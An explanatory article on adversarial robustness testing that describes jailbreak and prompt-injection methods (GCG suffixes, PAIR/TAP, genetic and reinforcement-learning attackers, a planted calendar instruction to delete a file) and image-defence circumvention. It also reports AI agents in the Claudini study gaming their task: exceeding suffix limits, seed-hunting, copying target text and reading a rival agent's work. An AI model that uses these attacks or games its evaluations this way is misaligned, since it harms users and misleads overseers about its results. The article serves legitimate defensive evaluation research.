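# Adversarial attacks as a test of AI model robustness, compared with fine-tuning and other defences

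## What an adversarial attack measures

An adversarial attack is a search for an input, or a change to a model's internals, that makes an AI model fail. Hostile users run these attacks, and so do researchers and AI developers who want to know how far they can trust a model or the defences around it. The practice developed on image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories, and later spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

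In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported an early case of a neural network misclassifying an image after a change that people could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction raised the model's error. The classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", though the two images look the same to a person (reprinted in the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

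Language models can fail without invisible noise in their input. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for ways to make dangerous materials but answer when the user presents the request as background for a spy thriller. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found a jailbreak of this kind by automated search. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model reads, to make it act against the user's intent. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting, and an attacker has written in the calendar that company policy requires deleting a certain file whenever a meeting moves. The injection works if the assistant deletes the file.

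In all of these cases an adversary chooses the input, which distinguishes an attack from an ordinary test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that fails once in a billion random trials with one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, while an attack that searches directly for the failure may find it in minutes.

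### Threat models and budgets

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what evidence would refute the claim of robustness. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a successful attack that uses a larger change may be worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim.

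An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

For images, researchers usually require the altered picture x′ to lie within a small distance ε of the original x. Under the most common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it because it is exact enough to measure. Text has no such convenient limit, since a jailbreak may rewrite the whole request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's robustness to prove an upper bound on its vulnerability, but the proof applies only to attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input, and jailbreaks and prompt injections do not. For those attacks, the paper states only that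 vulnerability often rises as robustness falls.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between black-box access to a score for every possible next word and access to only the finished text. Researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A secret design doesn't qualify, because it is hard to replace and can be extracted through queries.

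An attack's budget includes queries, computation, money and human time, and it varies greatly. GCG, a widely used gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other attacks send a single rewritten prompt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large budget because they do not consider a defence strongly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A large budget is appropriate for testing whether a defence works at all, but a company that wants to know whether casual attackers will get through its filter needs the success rate at a smaller budget. Readers cannot interpret a success rate for either purpose unless the budget is reported with it.

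### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the average correctness under the worst allowed change to each input. Write f for the model, y for the right answer to x, and N(x) for all the versions of x that the threat model permits:

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ min over x′ in N(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

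The term in curly brackets is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single x′ that the model gets wrong, among billions, brings an input's score to zero. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea with a loss L, which measures how wrong the model is. They take the largest loss the attacker can cause on each input and average it over inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls this average the adversarial risk. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, adversarial risk and robust accuracy add up to 100%.

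Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets (images, harmful requests, tasks) on which an attack succeeds within its budget. ASR and robust accuracy do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 38 of those. Counted over those 95 images, the ASR is 40%. Robust accuracy is 57%, because it is counted over all 100 images and includes the five original mistakes as failures.

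Research on language models mostly reports attack success rate (ASR), because a harmful request has no single correct label to compare the response with. A person or a program has to judge whether each response counts as a success, and judges disagree. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a jailbreak that had no successes under one automated judge and 56 out of 150 under another.

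### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it. If an attack fails, there may be no failure to find, or the search may not have been good enough to find it.

Uesato and colleagues state this formally. Nobody can check every x′ in N(x) for a network of realistic size, so evaluators replace "the worst allowed change" with "the worst change that my attack found". No attack can do more damage than the worst case, so the measured risk cannot exceed the true risk. An ordinary test score errs in either direction by chance, and a larger test set shrinks the error. The error from an imperfect attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and only a better attack, not a larger test set, can remove it.

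A model's accuracy can be much higher under a weak attack than under a strong one. PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs under the attacks in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues brought the same defence below 10% with a stronger search for images that the classifier would get wrong.

Measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the true failure rate for the inputs tested, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. These bounds hold only if the successes are genuine. A judge that mistakes refusals or nonsense for harmful answers can push measured ASR above the true rate, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They say that an empirical test of a defence can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

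For some networks, researchers can prove mathematically that no adversarial example exists within distance ε of a given picture. The guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues also judged that the best defences without such proofs often had much higher estimated robustness than any defence with one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on commercially used models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These attacks prove that the models can fail, but calculating how often attacks succeed would also require the number of attempts. The same paper points out that an organisation whose testers find no successful attacks is in a harder position, because it must decide what to do on partial or negative evidence.

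### The best single attack and the worst case for each input

Each attack gives only a bound, so it makes sense to run several, but the result depends on how one combines them. For example, a model might get ten inputs right when not under attack, but fail on inputs 1 to 4 under attack A and on inputs 3 to 7 under attack B.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Apparent robust accuracy |
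|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | x | x | x | x | | | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | x | x | x | x | x | | | | 50% |
| A or B | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | | | | 30% |

An evaluator who reports only the better attack's result gives a figure of 50%. But a real attacker can try A, see it fail on input 6, and switch to B. Only inputs 8, 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the figure should be 30%, and a third attack might lower it again. This per-input figure, which counts only the inputs that survive every attack, can't be higher than the best-attack figure, because any input that survives every attack also survives the best one. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to recommend the per-input count. It avoids reports that defence X does better against one attack and defence Y against another, which don't help readers choose between the defences.

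*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined two new gradient attacks with two existing attacks of different kinds, one of them black-box, into a standard tool for testing robustness. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

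*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published jailbreak methods against 10 language models, using one benchmark and one judge. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 29.5%, but six methods scored 0% against it and one scored 94%. One of the six was TAP, a well-known automated attack, so an evaluator who had used only TAP would have reported a perfect defence. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, had the lowest mean ASR of the ten, at 9.13%, yet one method succeeded against it 82% of the time. The mean describes an attacker who picks a method at random. An attacker who could try all 30 on every request would do at least as well as the best single method, succeeding at least 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 82% against GPT-OSS-120B.

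### Fine-tuning as a defence and as an attack

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, and it can be used both as a defence and as an attack. Developers use safety fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the same model to comply again, which is called a fine-tuning attack. Evaluators use the same attack to test whether the harmful behaviour was removed or only hidden. Fine-tuning attacks are a type of model tampering attack, which changes the model's weights or internal activations, while a jailbreak changes the prompt.

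Fine-tuning can be a defence or an attack, and the procedure is much the same in both roles, so claims about it can be ambiguous. "Fine-tuning works better than adversarial attacks" could mean that a safety-tuned model withstands jailbreaks, in which case the result is about a defence. It could also mean that retraining the weights exposed failures that no prompt had revealed, in which case the comparison is between two tests. How much a fine-tuning attack matters depends on the threat model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run one. If outsiders can reach the model only through a chat window, the same attack reveals more about what remains inside the model than about what a user could get out of it.

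Adversarial training defends a model by training it on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured both rates with the same fast one-step attack they had used in training. By the argument above, 17.9% is a lower bound on the true error rate, which could be much higher.

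### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and a checklist for testers

A static attack comes from a fixed set made before the defence existed, or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence under test.

A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on whether the attack adapts to its responses. Static attacks from a benchmark for AI agents succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a language model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. When Nasr and colleagues ran a search that adjusted to the model's responses, it succeeded 96% of the time. Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of static disguises for harmful requests succeeded in 0.04% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Fable 5 and 0.17% on Opus 4.8, while attacks that revised themselves step by step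 did best against both. The gap is sometimes small, though. Against the later Fable 5.1, persuasive rewordings sent once, with no feedback, succeeded 7.63% of the time, within a percentage point of a full tree search.

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide because, by their account, other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to rest on faulty or incomplete tests. Its checklist starts with flaws that can void a result altogether: a vague threat model, no adaptive attack on the complete system, no figure for accuracy on normal inputs, no released code or model. Many of the remaining items check the attack and not the defence, which makes sense if a failed attack might simply be a bad one:

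- An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one step.
- A larger allowed change should raise the success rate, and an unlimited change should bring it to 100%. If every pixel may move by half its range, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so accuracy above guessing at that point means that the attack is broken.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If success goes up, the search had not finished.
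- White-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, since they have more to work with. The reverse order suggests gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that the attack follows and leaves the failures in place.
- A newly invented attack should first break some models that everyone knows to be weak.

The guide warns readers not to follow the list blindly, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The items about pixel distance have no obvious counterpart for text, but a tester of language models can still double the attack budget, attack the undefended model for comparison and count results request by request. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues complained that most tests of language-model defences reused old prompts or ran generic attacks on small budgets, and called this worse than the practice in image research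 a decade earlier.

This leaves three questions. What do attacks find that other methods miss? How do safety fine-tuning, adversarial training and filters compare under serious attack? How well do these results hold once the attacker has studied the defence and adapted to it?

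## How attacks search for failures

Nearly every attack on an AI model follows the same loop. Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score each one by running it through the model, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next batch. The loop ends when a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out.

Attacks differ mostly in the kind of score they use. A gradient gives the attacker a direction in which to change every part of the input at once. A probability shows that one candidate came closer than another, but not what to change next. A plain refusal provides neither kind of information, so if almost every candidate is refused, the search amounts to random guessing.

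### Projected gradient descent on images

Attacks on images get the most informative score, because pixel values are close to continuous and a small change to a pixel usually makes a small change to the output. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Each step is:

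x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + a · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, and L is the model's loss. The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, and the sign of that number shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss. Every pixel moves by a fixed step a in the harmful direction. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

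The table shows the second step of an attack on a three-pixel picture, with a limit ε of 0.03 and a step size a of 0.02.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Allowed range | 0.47–0.53 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Current picture, x(1) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gradient at x(1) | +1.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| After a step of 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
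| After projection, x(2) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Pixel 1 overshot its range, so the projection brought it back to the edge. Pixels 2 and 3 reversed direction because their gradients at the new picture pointed the opposite way from those at the original. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues would not have reversed them, because it computes the gradient only once. It moves every pixel the full distance, which here would give 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83.

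PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss, so testers run it several times from random starting points within the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs produced many different altered images, but the final losses for each test image were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network that withstood PGD would also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

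The paper acknowledges that much higher peaks might exist in isolated spots. The experiment could hardly rule them out, since all 100,000 runs used the same method and would miss any peaks that method is bad at finding. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative, an assumption that fails under the gradient masking described earlier.

### Greedy coordinate gradient on text

PGD doesn't work directly on text because it relies on small changes to the input. A pixel can move from 0.50 to 0.52, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can only be replaced by another whole token. An attacker can follow the gradient to a point between tokens and then round to the nearest real ones, but the rounding may undo the gain. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens.

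Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, dealt with this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens called a suffix to a harmful request and changes it one token at a time. The attacker first chooses a target, which is the opening of a compliant answer, and then minimises

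L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

If the model gave a target's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole target would have a probability of 0.36 and the loss would be 1.02. The attack targets only the opening of the response because a model that has started to comply tends to continue complying. Zou and colleagues also made the target restate the request, because a search for a single word of agreement could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

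One GCG step goes as follows:

1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. This gives every token in the vocabulary an estimate of how the loss would change if that token took the position. Keep the best few at each position.
2. Pick 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists and run each resulting prompt through the model to get its true loss.
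3. Select the swap with the lowest loss.
4. Make that swap and start again from the new suffix.

The true losses in step 2 matter because the gradient only approximates the effect of very small changes. Swapping a token is a large change, so the gradient's estimates can be badly wrong. With the 32,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps, and GCG tries 512 of them per step. The full published budget of 256,000 queries is too small to try every swap once.

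An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically to GCG, but at each step it chooses one position and tries token swaps only there. Zou and colleagues report that AutoPrompt produced the exact target text in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous values instead of swapping tokens, never produced it.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text, such as GCG, unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work with the wording directly. GCG's success rate also varies a lot with the target. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) attacked two Llama models adapted to stop early and answer from an intermediate layer. On 50 harmful requests, GCG shortened to 150 steps succeeded 28% of the time against the full Llama 3 model and 4% when the model stopped at layer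 15 of 32. For Llama 2, the rates were 44% and 36%.

The 4% attack success rate against the shortened Llama 3 model does not establish that the model is safe, because shortening also made it much less capable. It scores 31% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 62% for the full model. GCG's final loss was also higher against the shortened model, so the search had made less progress. Reporting the final loss alongside the success rate lets readers see whether the optimiser stalled.

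### Transfer between models

Attackers who can't see a model's weights can still use a gradient attack. In a transfer attack, they run it on a model whose weights are public and send the resulting input to the target model.

To make suffixes that transfer to other models, Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix against many requests and several open models together, adding up the losses. The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. These suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Claude. These are 2023 models, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the optimisation, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.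 If so, transfer depends on how closely the two models are related, and an attacker would benefit from optimising against a model related to the target.

A transferred attack is usually weaker than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs to resist attacks. It kept 46% accuracy when they attacked it with full access and 64% under attacks transferred from other networks, so testing only with transferred attacks would have overstated its robustness by 18 points.

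### Language models as attackers

A language model can propose the candidates in ordinary sentences, without using gradients. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack design, credits PAIR and TAP with establishing this method. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt. The PAIR paper's title describes jailbreaking "in twenty queries". TAP arranges the revisions as a tree, so the attacker can pursue several at once and drop the weak branches.

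Nasr and colleagues built a genetic search, which keeps a pool of candidate prompts and makes new ones by altering the better ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro altered eight candidates at a time, using past attempts and the target's replies. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because a simple pass or fail wouldn't distinguish near misses from other failures. The program sorted candidates into a grid by length and diversity and kept only the best in each cell, to prevent similar prompts from filling the pool.

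Each genetic search could use up to 800 queries, and most levelled off after 100 to 200. In prompt-injection tests on agents without added defences, the search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. Against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries among those successes. These medians are far below GCG's 256,000 queries, but the comparison overstates the genetic search's advantage. GCG's figure is its full budget, while the medians count only the queries up to the first success, and each new batch in the genetic search also requires a long piece of reasoning from a large model.

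Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the attacker model's weights. Nasr and colleagues started with an attacker model that had no safety training. In each session it made five attempts at the same target and received the reply and a score after each one. The session's score was the best of the five. They ran 32 sessions per target, or 160 attempts, and the training algorithm then made the attacker more likely to repeat what it did in the better sessions. For jailbreaks, the score combined a harm classifier's verdict with the probability that the target gave to the desired text, so the attacker needed access to that probability as well as the reply.

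The attacker scored badly against one defence for a while, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. Against another defence, where the goal was to make the model print a certain phrase, the attacker found that a model is likely to echo a string repeated many times. Exploiting this raised the score but showed nothing about the defence. Any automated attack can go wrong in this way, because it optimises a score that only approximates real success.

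### Repeated sampling and human attackers

In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N random variations of a request, sends them all and keeps any that a judge marks as successful. The attacker doesn't use the results of one attempt to improve the next. The attack works because language models' outputs are partly random and because small changes of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. Its success rate rises with N.

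Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, object that unlimited retries confuse the strength of an attack with the amount of searching. They argue that even a well-trained model will eventually produce something unsafe given enough tries. Their own method searches once for reusable templates, then sends a single prompt per attempt. They report that it finds a failure in 1.01 to 2.81 queries on average and uses 0.03% to 4.96% of the tokens that rival methods use per success. How impressive these figures are depends on how one counts the work of building the templates, which took rounds of trial attacks on other models. The objection is fair when comparing attacks, but a real attacker may well retry a thousand times, so testers should include the number of tries in the attack budget they report.

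People run the same loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote a prompt injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised it. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so contestants kept working after their first success.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the genetic search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. A crowd clearly outdid a single run of the search, but this is narrower than Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that human attackers are still often better than automated ones. The human figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, possibly hundreds of people, whereas the search had one run with no restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, and the search beat the other two,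 so the result for a typical expert is close to even. Nasr and colleagues list most of these limitations themselves.

The table compares the families on four points.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost in the studies above | Transfer to other models | Ability to adapt to a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (images) | Weights and gradients | Few steps per run; loss levels off quickly | Works, but weaker than a direct attack | Low: a person must rewrite the loss |
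| GCG | Weights and gradients | 256,000 queries per suffix | From 2.1% to 84% on 2023 models | Low: a person must change the target or loss |
| Search led by a language model | Replies; scores help | Up to 800 queries, plus the attacker model | Readable prompts can serve as templates elsewhere | High: the attacker model revises from the replies |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies and a score, often with probabilities | 160 attempts per target, plus training | The trained attacker can start on a new target | High, if the score is sound |
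| Repeated sampling | Replies | N queries and a judge | Nothing learned that could transfer | None |
| Human red-teaming | Replies | Prize money and many hours | People carry ideas from one model to the next | Highest, but uneven between people |

The choice of attack usually depends on the attacker's access to the model. A developer testing its own model can use every method in the table, while an outsider with only a chat window has to use a method that doesn't need gradients or try a suffix developed on another model, which may not work.

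### Automating the design of attacks

People designed all the algorithms described so far. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave that job to an AI agent, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in a coding tool. The agent writes optimisation algorithms like GCG, which produce the suffixes, rather than writing attack prompts itself.

The agent follows the same four-step loop, but its candidates are whole algorithms. It starts with code and results for 33 published methods, then proposes a new variant, writes it in Python, runs it within a fixed computing budget, inspects the loss and tries again.

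One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make the model label a harmful message safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query. The team then ran them on 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using 300 times as much compute. The best published method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of the 40 queries, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs succeeded on 30 and 32. The published methods had reached a lower loss than the agent's algorithms on the development query, but did worse on the new ones.

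An abstract of the same work on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives rates of 40% for the agent's algorithms and at most 10% for existing methods. The agent's algorithms do better in both versions, but the large shift in both sets of rates suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

The other experiment tested optimisation alone. The algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 randomly chosen ones. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so only a better optimiser helps. By the paper's formula for compute, the budget allowed about 300,000 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model per target, close to GCG's published setting. For comparison, the team used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 settings for each of 25 of the published methods.

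On new targets across five models, the agent's best algorithm had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method and 3.23 for the best untuned one. On Llama-2-7B, however, the agent's algorithm did worse than plain GCG (4.49 versus 4.15), even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Results varied widely from target to target, so this difference may be noise.

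The team then tried these algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, the injection-resistant model described earlier, which had not been used to develop them. The attacks had to make the model output a single fixed word in place of an answer. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned published method on 82% of them. In *Claudini*, only the algorithm transfers, and it still needs the new model's gradients to produce each suffix, whereas the suffixes Zou and colleagues tested worked unchanged on models they had never been optimised against.

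Most of the agent's gain came from recombining and tuning published methods. Its best algorithm combines a published way of rescaling gradients with ADC, a published method that starts from blends of tokens and gradually narrows each position to one. In another run, the agent started with only GCG and internet access, and its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Tuning with Optuna alone lowered I-GCG's average loss from 3.43 to 2.51. These results suggest that earlier testers had been running these attacks well below their potential, which may explain part of the unreliability that Nasr and colleagues complained of.

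The agents also cheated. When Claude ran out of honest improvements in one safeguard run, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from suffixes that had already worked. The loss on the development query fell sharply, but the algorithms did no better on held-out queries. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could copy the target text into the starting input, and the team told it to stop. In a separate run, it read a rival agent's solutions on the shared computers and tried to build on them, so the team rewound the run. The loop needed human supervision, and without the held-out queries the team could have mistaken some of the cheating for progress.

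Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should survive an automated search of this kind before anyone accepts its claims. That is a reasonable minimum when testers can load the model and express its failure as a loss function. Their experiments don't cover systems that return only text, where the agent would have no gradients to use.

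## How image defences fooled their tests

Many image defences looked strong when published but were broken soon afterwards. One common reason was gradient masking, described earlier, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to attackers without removing the model's failures.

### How rounding stops an attack

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5. If the attacker nudges it to 0.541, the classifier still receives 0.5 and its output doesn't change, so the gradient for that pixel is zero, as it is at nearly every pixel value. PGD moves each pixel by a fixed step times the sign of its gradient, which is zero here, so even after a thousand steps the attack returns the original picture. The tester then records the same accuracy under attack as on ordinary pictures.

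Rounding does not remove the harmful inputs. With a limit ε of 0.03, the attacker can raise the pixel from 0.54 to as much as 0.57, and anything above 0.55 rounds to 0.6. Raising the pixel by only 0.02, to 0.56, therefore changes the value the classifier receives from 0.5 to 0.6, five times the attacker's change.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past such defences with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the whole defence, rounding included, to see what the classifier does with it. When computing the gradient, however, the attacker treats the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. With g for the rounding step and f for the classifier:

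gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

The approximation is reasonable because g(x) stays close to x, so the two rise together over any sizeable distance. In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5. If the gradient is positive, the attacker moves the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56, and the classifier receives 0.6. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must keep the real rounding when running the picture forward through the model. When Athalye and colleagues used smooth substitutes in both directions against two other defences, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

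### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They describe three forms and a counter to each.

Rounding produces shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. So does thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker again uses BPDA, replacing each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass.

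Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the picture or switching off some of the network's neurons. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The counter, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages over many choices:

gradient of the average output = average of the gradients ≈ (1/n) × sum of the gradients from n random draws

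Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that drops neurons at random.

Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defences that run a long loop before classifying. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a loop to find the picture closest to the input among those an image generator can produce, and classifies that picture instead. The gradient of a loop is a product with one factor for each pass. A hundred passes shrink the gradient to about 10^−30 if every factor is 0.5, and inflate it to about 10^30 if every factor is 2.

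Attackers can counter this with reparameterisation. They use a function h that turns a short code z into a picture that the loop g would leave unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). They can then search over codes instead of pixels, without differentiating through the loop. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among its outputs, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier required. These would have defeated a perfect version of the defence, but the real loop was imperfect and altered the pictures, which undid the attack. The team used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

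### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

| Defence | Type of obfuscation | Original result under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
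|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rounding and JPEG compression | Shattered; some also stochastic | Over 60% accuracy for the strongest | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | Designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Designers tried only a one-step attack | 0% |
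| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Under 5% of attacks succeeded on the strongest model | 55% |

The rows use different pictures and different limits on the changes, so the table supports comparisons across a row but not down a column.

The designers of random resizing considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT made it practical. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on that defence as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero.

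The detector measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread. Its designers had argued that it was hard to evade, but they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. The team evaded it without an adaptive attack, by ignoring the detector and making adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

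The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031. The other kept 15% at half that limit. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defence.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. Four match items in the 2019 checklist described earlier, such as black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones, or attacks succeeding less than 100% of the time even when allowed unlimited changes. The fifth is that testing 100,000 or more random points within the allowed range finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.

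The original papers often contained signs that their attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another model. The transferred examples were more effective despite using less information about the defended model, so the white-box attack must have been at fault. The BPDA attack later reduced accuracy to 30%.

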